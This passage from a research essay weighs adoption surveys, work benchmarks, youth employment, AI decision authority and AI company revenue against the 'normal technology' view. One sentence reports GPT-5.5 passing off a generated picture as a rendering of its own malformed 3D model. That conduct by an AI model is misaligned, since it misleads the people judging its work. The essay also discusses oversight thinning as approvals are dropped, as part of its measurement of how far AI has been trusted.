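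Hours of use are the best test of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that the share of work hours assisted by generative AI rose from 4.1% to 6.3% between late 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. The latest figure is well above the 0.5–3.5% range Narayanan has cited. It amounts to about two and a half hours of a 40-hour week for the average worker, including those who don't use AI. Workers estimate that AI saves them 2.2% of their hours, or a little under an hour a week, though few people can know how long a task would have taken without it.

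Most of this increase came from additional users. Dividing assisted hours by the share of workers who used AI in the past week suggests that a typical user had AI help for about one working hour in seven at the start of the period and one in six at the end. If assisted hours followed a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, they would reach half of all working hours around 2035. That would be too slow to count as an abrupt transition, but quick for a process that is supposed to take decades.

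Use is also uneven among people who do the same work. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that more than 80% of occupations have at least a fifth of their workers using AI, but only 40% have at least half. The share of tasks for which at least half of workers use AI is less than 3%. The underlying paper, by Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), calls adoption "widespread but shallow". If one accountant uses AI and another doesn't, the model's capability is probably not what is holding the second one back. This supports the normal-technology account of slow adoption, but it also means that use could grow a lot without better models.

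### What businesses report

The U.S. Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey is the main official source on AI use by firms. The bureau selects about 1.2 million employer businesses a year and contacts 200,000 of them every two weeks (*Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology*, 2026). Participation is voluntary. When the bureau added detailed questions on AI in the winter of 2025–26, about 10% responded, or some 117,000 businesses (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 2026). The bureau adjusts for differences in response by state, sector and size, but businesses that use AI may still be more or less willing to answer than similar businesses that do not.

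Small changes in a survey question can affect measured AI use more than a year of growth does. Until November 2025, the US Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in "producing goods or services", and about 10% said yes. When it broadened the question to any business function, the figure jumped to 17%. In October 2026, it replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence or SI" to comply with an executive order. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) sets out all three wordings. The headline figure hardly moved after the latest change, going from 24.6% to 24.2% and then 25.0% (Kent Applied, *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*). However, more businesses now answer that they do not know (IBTimes UK, *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*, 2026).

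Comparisons are safer within a single wording of the survey question. Under the original question, use rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% two years later. Under the broader one, it rose from 17.3% to 24.6% in less than eleven months. Both increases correspond to a *k* of about 0.5, assuming a ceiling of 100%, so the larger yearly gains are what an S-curve produces as it approaches its midpoint. But Poleg, in *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, estimates that growth under the original question sped up from 1.2 to 4.4 percentage points a year around August 2024, though the paper treats this date as exploratory.

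Businesses' own forecasts are another check, because an abrupt change would probably surprise many of them. TechInformed describes a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper that compares expected AI use with actual use six months later. In late 2025, just over 20% of businesses expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026. The next forecasts were slightly too low. Between December and May, no more than 23% expected to use AI within six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), and by early October 24.6% were using it. A much larger gap between forecast and actual use, repeated over several quarters, would be a warning sign.

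Other surveys report far higher use. The AI Index cites a McKinsey survey in which 88% of organizations used AI, and *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found that 69% of firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia did. The Census Bureau gives a shop with three employees the same weight as a bank with 50,000. When Bonney and colleagues weighted firms by employment instead, the share using AI in the winter survey was 32% rather than 18%. They also found that employees sometimes use AI at firms that have not formally adopted it, which helps explain why workers report more use than employers do.

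Few businesses have reorganized around AI. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, notes that 64% of adopters in the winter survey made no changes to their business to use it. The 15% that built new workflows are about 3% of all firms. Most adopters (57%) used AI in three or fewer business functions. In a Gallup survey described in The National CIO Review's *Workplace AI Growth Continues Despite Limited System Change*, 65% of employees at organizations that had adopted AI said it made them more productive, but only about 10% strongly agreed that it had transformed how their organization works.

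### Adoption that would signal a break

If safety-critical or regulated fields began adopting proven systems within months rather than years, that would be stronger evidence of a break from the normal pattern than a large number of users. Narayanan and Kapoor expect long delays in these fields because mistakes have serious consequences and institutions have to satisfy themselves that a system is safe. User numbers alone would not be enough to show a break.

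At first sight health care seems to contradict them. In the last Census reading before the October change of wording, 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses used AI, compared with 24.6% of all businesses. In May, finance and insurance stood at 33.9%. But a clinic that drafts letters with AI counts as a user in this survey, just like one that relies on it for diagnosis. Among firms using generative AI in any sector, 85% used it to write or edit documents and email. The figures therefore show that regulated industries are willing to use AI somewhere in the business, and say little about delays in the work that regulators worry about. (How much authority people give AI over decisions is a separate question.)

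Radiology is a better test because the forecast was specific. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. In his slides, Narayanan cites projections that the profession will grow for decades. He suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks, and does not attribute the projected growth to anything radiologists have been shown to do better than AI. If hospitals began to replace radiologists within a year or two of an AI system being shown to work, that would be strong evidence against his account.

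The other sign would be firms built around AI rapidly displacing established ones. A new company can design its routines for AI from the start instead of having to change existing ones. If new companies could take over whole industries this way, AI could spread through the economy without waiting for established firms to adapt.

There is little evidence so far that new companies are using AI to displace established ones. In Willison's analysis of the Census data, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI by early October 2026, compared with 21–24% of firms with fewer than 50. Established companies are therefore adopting AI, although size is only a rough guide to age. Yotzov and colleagues found higher use at younger firms, but nine in ten of the executives they surveyed reported that AI had no effect on their own firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. On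 average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three. Such a survey would miss some displacement because firms that had already closed could not answer. The share of each industry's sales that goes to companies founded since 2022 would measure displacement more directly.

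## How much work do AI agents do in place of people?

Surveys of adoption mostly count people who use AI to help with their own work. AI agents, which plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, could do the work in people's place. How far this has gone depends on whether "the share of labor performed by AI" is measured in tasks, hours, wages or the value of what a firm sells.

### Four ways to count

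Suppose an insurance agency has 25 employees who together work 1,000 hours a week on 20 kinds of task. They earn $50 an hour on average, and the agency takes in $100,000 a week. It then gives AI eight of the tasks, including data entry and appointment reminders. Clerks earning $25 an hour used to spend 200 hours a week on those tasks. The change also lets the agency sell one small product, online travel insurance, with no human involvement.

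| Meaning of "share of labor" | Calculation | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 8 of 20 kinds of task | 40% |
| Hours replaced | 200 of 1,000 hours | 20% |
| Wage bill | $5,000 of $50,000 | 10% |
| Output value | $4,000 of travel insurance in $100,000 of sales | 4% |

All four figures are accurate. The share of tasks is the largest here because AI took over many small, cheap tasks, but the order depends on which work AI takes over. If AI took over only the pricing of complex policies, which occupied one expert for 40 hours a week at $250 an hour, it would account for 5% of the tasks, 4% of the hours and 20% of the wage bill. Output value is the hardest of the four to measure because most products combine the work of people and machines, and someone has to decide how much of the value to attribute to each.

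AI's share of work is even harder to measure when AI does work that nobody would have paid a person to do. Suppose the agency also has AI review a recording of every customer call, which would take people 1,000 hours a week. If work is measured by the hours people would need to do it, AI now does 1,200 hours and the staff do 800, so AI's share has risen from 20% to 60%. But the call reviews took no work away from employees, and the agency would never have paid clerks $25,000 a week to do them. The agency could truthfully say that AI does most of its work, even though AI has replaced only a fifth of its labor. Similarly, AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, but some of that code might not otherwise exist.

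Hours and wages replaced are the most useful measures of whether AI is taking over from people, because they leave out this additional work. But they don't show whether anyone lost a job, because the agency could either dismiss five clerks or send them out to visit clients.

### Tests on paid work

Researchers can test whether AI can do paid work before anyone hires it. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, uses real freelance projects, including floor plans, 3D models, animations and data analysis. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the researchers collected 550 projects from freelancers on Upwork and kept 240. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and three human evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects in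 which most of them think the AI's work is at least as good, so that a reasonable client would accept it.

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced the index in October 2025 in *Remote Labor Index*, when the best agent managed 2.5%. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, or about 38 of the 240 projects. (Some press reports give 16.1%, because evaluators had at first graded only 218 of Fable 5's projects, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026).)

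If the projects were a random sample, the margin of error would be about five percentage points either way, so chance probably doesn't explain the rise. But the test conditions also improved. The first agents had a budget of $30 per project. The newer ones had better software, a second AI agent to criticize their drafts, and $50 to spend, or $150 in Fable 5's case. The $150 limit is not far below the $200 that the median project cost when a person did it.

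Fable 5 still fell short on about five projects in six. Success rates did not fall on projects that had taken people longer. Agents finish some long coding and art projects in minutes but cannot reliably transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. The share of projects they can do may therefore differ a good deal from the share of human work hours those projects represent. People are also still needed to evaluate the results. GPT-5.5 falsely presented a picture from an image generator as a rendering of its malformed 3D model of a bathroom. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge, the judge rated GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, while human evaluators rated it at 6.3%.

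GDPval covers more of the economy. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in nine large American industries, according to OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025). Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience created the tasks from real work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Experts from the same occupation compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. In the first results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in just under half of the 220 tasks tested. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, found that the leading models were improving roughly linearly.

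The highest GDPval score OpenAI has since reported is 84.9%, for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announces a newer model, does not include a GDPval result. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first on its own version of the test, with a rating of 1866, but that rating compares models with one another and does not convert into a share of tasks.

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval |
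|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 240 completed freelance projects | 1,320 tasks based on professional work |
| Passing standard | A client would accept the work as at least equal to the freelancer's | An expert rates the work equal to or better than a professional's |
| Best score at launch | 2.5% | Just under 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 84.9% |
| Best score reported since | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) | 84.9% (GPT-5.5) |

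GPT-5.5 passes most of GDPval but fails nearly all of the Remote Labor Index. One explanation, according to Windfall Trust's *Brief #1*, is that GDPval gives detailed instructions, whereas the freelance clients in the Remote Labor Index leave more unsaid. The Remote Labor Index also includes much more design, video and audio work, for which an agent has to operate professional software. Whether AI appears able to do "most knowledge work" therefore depends on which test is used.

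Even perfect scores on both GDPval and the Remote Labor Index would not show that AI could replace the people who do these jobs. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on such tests to go along with real usefulness, but note that the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained. GDPval gives a model one attempt and no chance to ask questions, and the Remote Labor Index excludes projects that involve dealing directly with clients. The tests therefore leave out work such as a lawyer's, who may have to talk to a client for an hour before it is clear that anyone needs a legal brief.

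*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) examines how AI's share of tasks grows, using more than 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers on over 6,000 text-based tasks. It found that AI improved mostly continuously across a broad range of tasks, rather than in sudden jumps that each mastered a narrow group. If this continues, workers in any one occupation should get some warning, although many occupations could be affected at once. The study covers only work that a language model could plausibly do, so it provides little evidence about the rest of the economy.

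Demand for freelancers is changing in a less one-sided way than the test scores might suggest. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand was shifting between kinds of service and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours. Both companies benefit from such a finding, and growth in one kind of project can hide losses in another. Still, a client who can automate a project may spend the savings on a more ambitious one.

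### Young workers in exposed jobs

If AI were replacing people on a large scale, employment should fall first in the occupations whose tasks AI does best. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) looks for this pattern in American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. It divides occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how much of the work language models could do or speed up.

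Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while employment in the other three groups grew by about 10%. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% a year earlier. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers. Companies have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and the declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them.

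A gap of 19% does not mean that 19% of these young people lost work. A graduate who becomes an electrician instead of a programmer widens the gap twice, by lowering employment in one group and raising it in the other. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds at these firms was about 2% below its 2022 level. Together, these figures imply that growth in less exposed jobs made up for roughly two-thirds of the loss in exposed ones, though not necessarily for the same people.

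Higher interest rates, a slump in technology, remote work and the aftermath of the pandemic could each have produced some of the pattern. The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms and computer occupations, and when they adjust for remote work and exposure to interest rates. It also kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. But it shrinks when they adjust for education. Jobs exposed to AI tend to require more education, so graduates may face a separate problem, or the adjustment may remove part of AI's effect. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore describe their results as early indicators and do not claim to have measured what AI caused.

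The effects of remote work are especially hard to separate from those of AI because both affect many of the same jobs. *Is it AI or is it remote work that's spiking youth unemployment?* (Dobson, 2026) describes research suggesting that remote work weakens employers' incentive to hire young people. In France, *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (Journal du Net, 2026) reports a 28% fall in junior hiring in office occupations and notes that the jobs best suited to remote work are also easier to automate.

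Lower staff turnover is another explanation for the French evidence. The Banque de France's *Generative AI*, published in October 2026, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since the end of 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer employees were also leaving their jobs, and total employment at firms that used AI heavily did not differ significantly from that at other firms. A company of 100 people that loses ten a year has to hire ten to stay the same size. If only seven leave, it has to hire only seven, so hiring falls by 30% while the number of jobs stays the same. Young people looking for a first job still have fewer openings.

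Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI caused the drop in youth hiring in Canada, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). Head Topics reported in November 2026 that hiring of young Canadians had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which a generally weak job market would explain better than AI would. A weak job market fits the American data less well, since young people's employment in less exposed jobs grew in the United States.

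### Layoffs, unemployment and labor's share of income

Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 American layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That averages about 5,000 a month, while the government's job turnover survey normally records more than a million layoffs and discharges a month. The pace has probably risen, since the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas of more than 100,000 AI-attributed job cuts in the first half of 2026.

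Employers' explanations are weak evidence in either direction. An executive may prefer to credit AI for cuts caused by poor sales or earlier overhiring. But a company that stops replacing people who leave never appears in the count, and the payroll data suggest that this is the more common way to adjust. AI also creates jobs. Goldman Sachs estimates that construction employment tied to data centers is 319,000 jobs above trend, more than all the layoffs it counts, though people laid off from other occupations, such as copywriting, may not be able to take those jobs.

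HRD America reported in December that American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, while hiring stalled and payrolls shrank by 6,000. A rate that low is hard to reconcile with mass displacement. It could still miss milder displacement, because it counts only people without jobs who are looking for work. It leaves out people who give up looking or return to university, as well as a former accountant who now drives for a delivery service. Unemployment can also stay low despite little hiring if the number of people seeking work grows slowly.

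The income data are more worrying. Employees' pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to a December report in the International Business Times. Gross domestic income is the counterpart of GDP and adds up what everyone earns from production. On present figures, 2026 will be the first year since records began in 1929 in which employees receive less than half. As employees' share falls, capital's share rises, which is the change Nordhaus tested for.

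That trend dates from about 2000, well before AI could have been responsible. Gross domestic income also includes depreciation, so investment in chips and software that quickly become obsolete can lower labor's share without replacing anyone. It includes sales taxes and tariffs too, and raising them has the same effect. The 49.6% leaves out the earnings of the self-employed, some of which are pay for work. Crossing 50% has no special economic meaning, and a faster decline than before would be better evidence that AI had changed something.

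### What would count as a break

The clearest sign that AI is departing from the pattern of a normal technology would be employment falling across many occupations while output rises, with displaced workers unable to move to other tasks. A recession is the more likely cause if output falls too. If output rises while only a few occupations shrink, that is ordinary automation. For example, tractors eliminated most farm work, and over several decades the workers and their children found other jobs.

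Past automation has not caused lasting mass unemployment because workers could move to other work. Clark (2026, *Import AI 464*) asks whether AI's abilities will now expand faster than the range of work in which people keep a comparative advantage. People can have this advantage even if AI is better at everything. Suppose an AI agent could earn $500 an hour writing software or $50 an hour keeping accounts, and there are too few agents to do both. Their owners will assign them to software, and people will keep the accounts. This protection lasts only while AI capacity is scarce. Once another agent costs $5 an hour to run, someone will use it for accounting too, and a person would have to match that price or find work that AI cannot do.

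Fallback jobs are worth tracking. The Irish Times' *The gig economy faces its AI apocalypse* (2026) argues that AI is dismantling gig work, which many people turn to after losing a regular job. Uber has warned that driverless taxis could eventually leave less work for drivers who rely on it as a safety net. If accountants and drivers lost work at the same time, neither group could easily switch to the other's occupation.

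The American economy shows one part of this pattern, since output is growing while hiring has stalled, but there has been no broad decline in employment. In the payroll records, total employment rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI rose by about 4%. A break from the pattern of a normal technology would become more likely if the gap spread from new graduates to experienced workers, if dismissals replaced reduced hiring as its main cause, or if less exposed occupations stopped taking in young workers. The most direct evidence would come from tracking how many people who lose exposed jobs are working a year later, and how much they earn.

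## How much decision authority has been handed to AI systems?

Decision authority is what people permit an AI system to do without their approval. It differs from capability, which is what the system can do without help. An AI agent can do a person's work without having the authority to act on the result. For example, an insurer might let AI price every policy but require an underwriter to sign each one. If the insurer later stops requiring the signature, the AI will decide what customers pay, even though it is no more capable than before.

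How much decision authority AI systems hold is a better guide than test scores to whether AI is still a normal technology. Higher scores are consistent with AI being normal or not, but Narayanan and Kapoor's view that it is normal depends on institutions giving up control slowly. A rapid transfer of authority would count against their view, and it could happen without any new model.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) argues that models could handle more autonomy than people give them, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". It cites an estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 had an even chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, only about one turn in a thousand lasted longer than 42 minutes, where a turn runs from the user's instruction until the agent stops.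 The comparison is loose, because METR's figure is the time a person would need and Anthropic's is the time the agent ran.

### From operator to observer

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels of autonomy by the role left to the person. The right-hand column applies them to an imaginary shop that uses AI for refunds.

| Level | Person's role | Refunds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | A clerk decides each refund and has AI draft the email |
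| 2 | Collaborator | The clerk and the AI share the cases and correct each other's work |
| 3 | Consultant | The AI leads, and asks the clerk about policy and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The AI pays refunds, but the clerk must approve large or unusual ones |
| 5 | Observer | The AI pays all refunds, and the clerk can watch or switch it off |

The approver in this table sees only the exceptions, so a person who approves every step is closer to an operator. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes a similar scale for programmers. At its upper end, agents work through a queue of tasks and a person steps in only when something fails.

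These levels don't measure the stakes of a decision. Anthropic had Claude rate agents' actions from 1 to 10 for autonomy and risk. Sending meeting reminders averaged 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. A hospital that let AI prescribe at level 4 would therefore hand over more authority than an office that let it send reminders at level 5.

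### What usage data show

Anthropic's study covers late 2025 and early 2026 and draws on Claude Code sessions and 998,481 actions by agents that customers built on Claude.

Between October and January, the 99.9th percentile of turn length in Claude Code, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth, whereas better models alone would probably have produced a jump at each release. The figure fell somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users doubled within weeks. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds throughout. The 99.9th percentile is based on so few turns that it depends heavily on who is using the product. It also falls when a faster model finishes the same job sooner, even if people supervise the model no more closely.

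Claude Code normally asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch to automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 did it in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching for trouble instead of checking each action in advance. This is plausible, though people who run 750 sessions within five months may have been more trusting from the start. If Anthropic is right, a low interruption rate could mean either that the user is approving every action by hand or that nobody is watching.

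Among the customers' agents, 80% of actions came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and a person seemed to be involved in 73%. About 8,000 actions in the sample (0.8%) looked irreversible. Human involvement was lower for the most complex work (67%) than for the simplest (87%), partly because approving each of hundreds of steps is impractical.

Claude classified the actions and sometimes detected a person where there was none, so Anthropic treats the figures for human involvement as upper limits. The figures may also miss some human review, because Anthropic cannot see whether a customer's employees check the work later. The sample is of actions rather than agents, so an agent that makes a thousand small edits to a program counts a thousand times as much as one that makes a single payment. Nearly half of the actions were software engineering.

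The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, measures how often people delegate a task instead of collaborating on it. The March edition (Anthropic, 2026) sorts conversations into five types. Two count as automation: "directive" conversations, in which the user hands over a whole task, and "feedback loops", in which the user mainly returns the result for changes. In the other three, which count as augmentation, people refine work with Claude, learn from it or have it check their own work.

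*Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) analyzed a million conversations with the Claude chatbot and a million transcripts from business customers, and found that the directive share had risen from 27% to 39% in eight months. This apparent rapid transfer of authority did not continue. According to Anthropic, the automated share of chatbot conversations fell by four percentage points to 45% in November 2025, while augmentation rose to 52%. PPC Land reports 53% for augmentation in February 2026.

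Some of the heaviest delegators may have moved to agents, which the chatbot figures leave out. In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) rated autonomy from 1 to 5 and found it averaged 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in the chatbot and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work. Most of the difference came from people delegating more in Claude Code when they asked for the same kind of output. A typical blog post took 13 rounds of conversation in the chatbot or Cowork but a single prompt in Claude Code. Among sessions using the same model, Sonnet, the gap was still 0.26 points, so autonomy depends on the product as well as the model.

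Anthropic also linked usage data to a survey of about 9,700 users. Users who delegated more to AI thought it could do a larger share of their work. They might have formed this belief by delegating, or delegated because they already held it. About 30% of respondents worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of American employees, so the survey is a poor guide to workers in general.

Delegation has gone furthest inside AI companies. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August agents worked six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. The Korean summary *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026) adds that about 80% of the time in interactive sessions was spent waiting for a person. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing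 nature of work*, notes that the study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. If managers think it does, they have a reason to require fewer approvals, even if the agents have not become more reliable.

### Decisions and permissions inside AI companies

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes two ways to find out how much AI influences a company's largest decisions, which records of how people use a coding agent cannot show. Both are part of a larger set of metrics for AI research.

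The first indicator is a survey of researchers about high-stakes decisions, such as launching a training run, dividing computing power among teams or releasing a model. Respondents would mark whether AI proposed options, supplied analysis, drafted documents, raised a risk that changed the decision, or made a recommendation that people adopted with little change. They would also rate how crucial AI's role was and describe how people oversaw it. If managers nearly always adopt AI's recommendations, they have handed over much of the decision even though they still formally approve it. These judgments are subjective, and researchers may understate AI's role to protect their reputations. The survey also would not measure whether the decisions were good.

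The second is a list of what AI systems may do and how much human review each action requires. Entries might include changing production code, starting a training run and opening sensitive data. If an entry changed from "a person approves" to "no review" between one year and the next, the company would have handed over authority. Companies already set such permissions for their agents, so they would mainly need to document them consistently.

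A list of the actions AI may take without review describes the rules, but practice may differ. Managers may grant exceptions freely or approve requests without reading them, which is a real danger when agents produce more than anyone can read. The list also doesn't show how reliable the AI is, so a company with a long list could be reckless or could have good reason to trust its systems. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading such metrics together. They would be concerned if AI's part in high-stakes decisions grew while defects in its work became more common. They suggest that companies report some of this information to governments in confidence, because the survey answers could reveal strategy. The public might then see only industry totals or nothing at all.

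### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has a formal procedure for giving AI decision authority in stages. In October 2026 it began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, and physicians check its prescriptions less as the pilot proceeds.

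| Patients | What physicians do | Error rate still possible after a perfect record |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approve every prescription | About 3% |
| Up to the 500th | Review decisions afterwards | About 0.6% |
| After the 500th | Check a weekly sample | Depends on the size of the sample |

The right-hand column uses the statistical rule of thumb that if reviewers find no errors in *n* cases, they can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*. Even a perfect record when the AI begins to prescribe without prior approval would therefore be consistent with an error rate of 3%. The weekly checks provide even weaker evidence. If physicians checked 20 prescriptions a week and 1% of all prescriptions were wrong, they would have only an 18% chance of seeing an error in a given week.

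The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for 12 months and relaxes certain rules for the participating company without endorsing its technology. Utah had already been letting the company Doctronic use AI to renew existing prescriptions since January. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that this pilot covers 191 common drugs. According to *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) describes a stricter first stage, with 250 reviews for each class of drug.

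Nolla's AI therefore reaches the final stage after at most 500 reviewed patients, compared with at least 1,250 for Doctronic's, although starting a treatment is usually a bigger decision than renewing one. Utah may be giving AI more authority on less evidence, or the difference may reflect that acne creams are less dangerous than drugs for diabetes or high blood pressure.

A third pilot, for psychiatric renewals, ties authority more directly to performance. DevStyler reports that the AI must agree with physicians in more than 98% of the first 250 cases (at most four disagreements) and 99% of the next 1,000. Agreement is an imperfect test because the physician and the AI could both miss the same problem, but it is better than moving to the next stage after a fixed number of patients regardless of the results.

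Experts looking at the same pilot have disagreed about how much evidence is enough. In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the Doctronic program. The board strongly recommended suspending the program, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The law firm also describes a comparison with the decisions of supervising clinicians and notes that the incidents reported so far ranged from no risk to "minor-to-moderate" risk for patients. The state replied to the board in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) and let the pilot continue.

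### Is authority growing faster than the evidence?

Delegation is arguably already moving unusually fast. In Utah, AI went from renewing prescriptions to writing its first new ones in nine months, and Anthropic's agents now work far more hours than its staff. The usual reply is that people have always given machines more authority as the machines proved reliable. Airlines, for example, let autopilots hold a course decades before letting them land. Anthropic's data on individual users mostly support this reply, since automatic approval spread gradually as users gained experience, and the longest turns did not suddenly lengthen with each new model.

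Authority could shift to AI abruptly even if it always followed reliability. If AI proved itself in most professions within two years, cautious institutions could hand over a great deal of authority in that time. The normal-technology view also depends on the evidence accumulating slowly. Utah's thresholds may not ensure that, because a popular service could treat 500 patients in a few days. Rare or delayed harms would slow the process more, since some take years to appear however many patients are treated.

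A clearer sign that AI is departing from the normal pattern would be its authority growing faster than the evidence of its reliability. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 unreviewed decisions a month after 500 reviewed cases without an error. Its error rate could still be 0.6%, or six bad decisions a month. If it later makes 100,000 unreviewed decisions a month after 5,000 reviewed cases without an error, its possible error rate falls to 0.06%, but it could now make 60 bad decisions a month. If regulators and companies repeatedly accepted such increases for decisions at least as serious, caution would no longer be slowing AI down in the way Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

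Organizations have trusted unreliable software before, so hasty delegation to AI would not by itself prove a discontinuous transition. Their response to failures would be more informative. If AI is a normal technology, a serious error should lead them to restore approvals, at least for a while, and they should hand over authority more slowly in law, medicine and finance than in programming, where people can easily test the output. It would be a bad sign if organizations kept removing approvals after serious errors, especially if they also gave AI unreviewed control of critical systems, which both groups oppose.

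## What do AI company revenue and infrastructure spending show?

Companies publish figures on AI sales and investment sooner than governments can detect a change in productivity. Spending on data centers depends on what investors expect AI to earn, while revenue depends on what customers will pay now. Neither equals the value AI creates. Suppose a law firm pays $200 a month for a model that saves $1,000 of its lawyers' time each month, and the developer spends $300 a month on computing to serve the firm. The developer collects a fifth of the value the model creates and loses $100 a month. Another firm might pay the same $200 for a trial that saves no time.

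### How a month of sales becomes an annual figure

AI companies often report annualized revenue, or run rate, which scales up a recent month's sales to a full year. Anthropic multiplies usage fees from the past 28 days by 13 and adds a month of subscription fees multiplied by 12, according to Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*. If customers paid $5.5 billion for usage and $0.8 billion for subscriptions, the run rate would be $81.1 billion. (Anthropic reported about $81 billion for the end of October 2026, but this split is invented.)

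A fast-growing company's run rate is far above its revenue in any past year. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had a combined run rate of $30.5 billion in December 2025, but their revenue for all of 2025 was only about $17 billion, according to Ajeya Cotra's blog Planned Obsolescence. Growth estimates also vary because estimates of the starting figure differ. Sage, which ran the forecasting survey Cotra had entered, put the December 2024 run rate at about $4.5 billion, which means the run rate grew nearly sevenfold in 2025. Cotra had also heard an estimate of $6.4 billion, which would make the growth less than fivefold.

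A single strong month can also be misleading. Anthropic's run rate rose 14% in October, from about $71 billion to $81 billion. At that pace, revenue would grow almost fivefold in a year, but the filing that disclosed the figure warns that growth will slow, possibly sharply. It also says that holidays affect the run rate and that no outside party has verified it.

AI companies' revenues are also hard to add together because the companies count sales differently. Anthropic counts the full value of sales made through cloud partners, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). If a customer pays a cloud company $100 for a model and the cloud company keeps $20, the first method records $100 in revenue and the second records $80.

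### Revenue up to late 2026

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26 to go public. The filing and its later amendments provide much firmer figures than run rates. OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from press reports of what it told investors.

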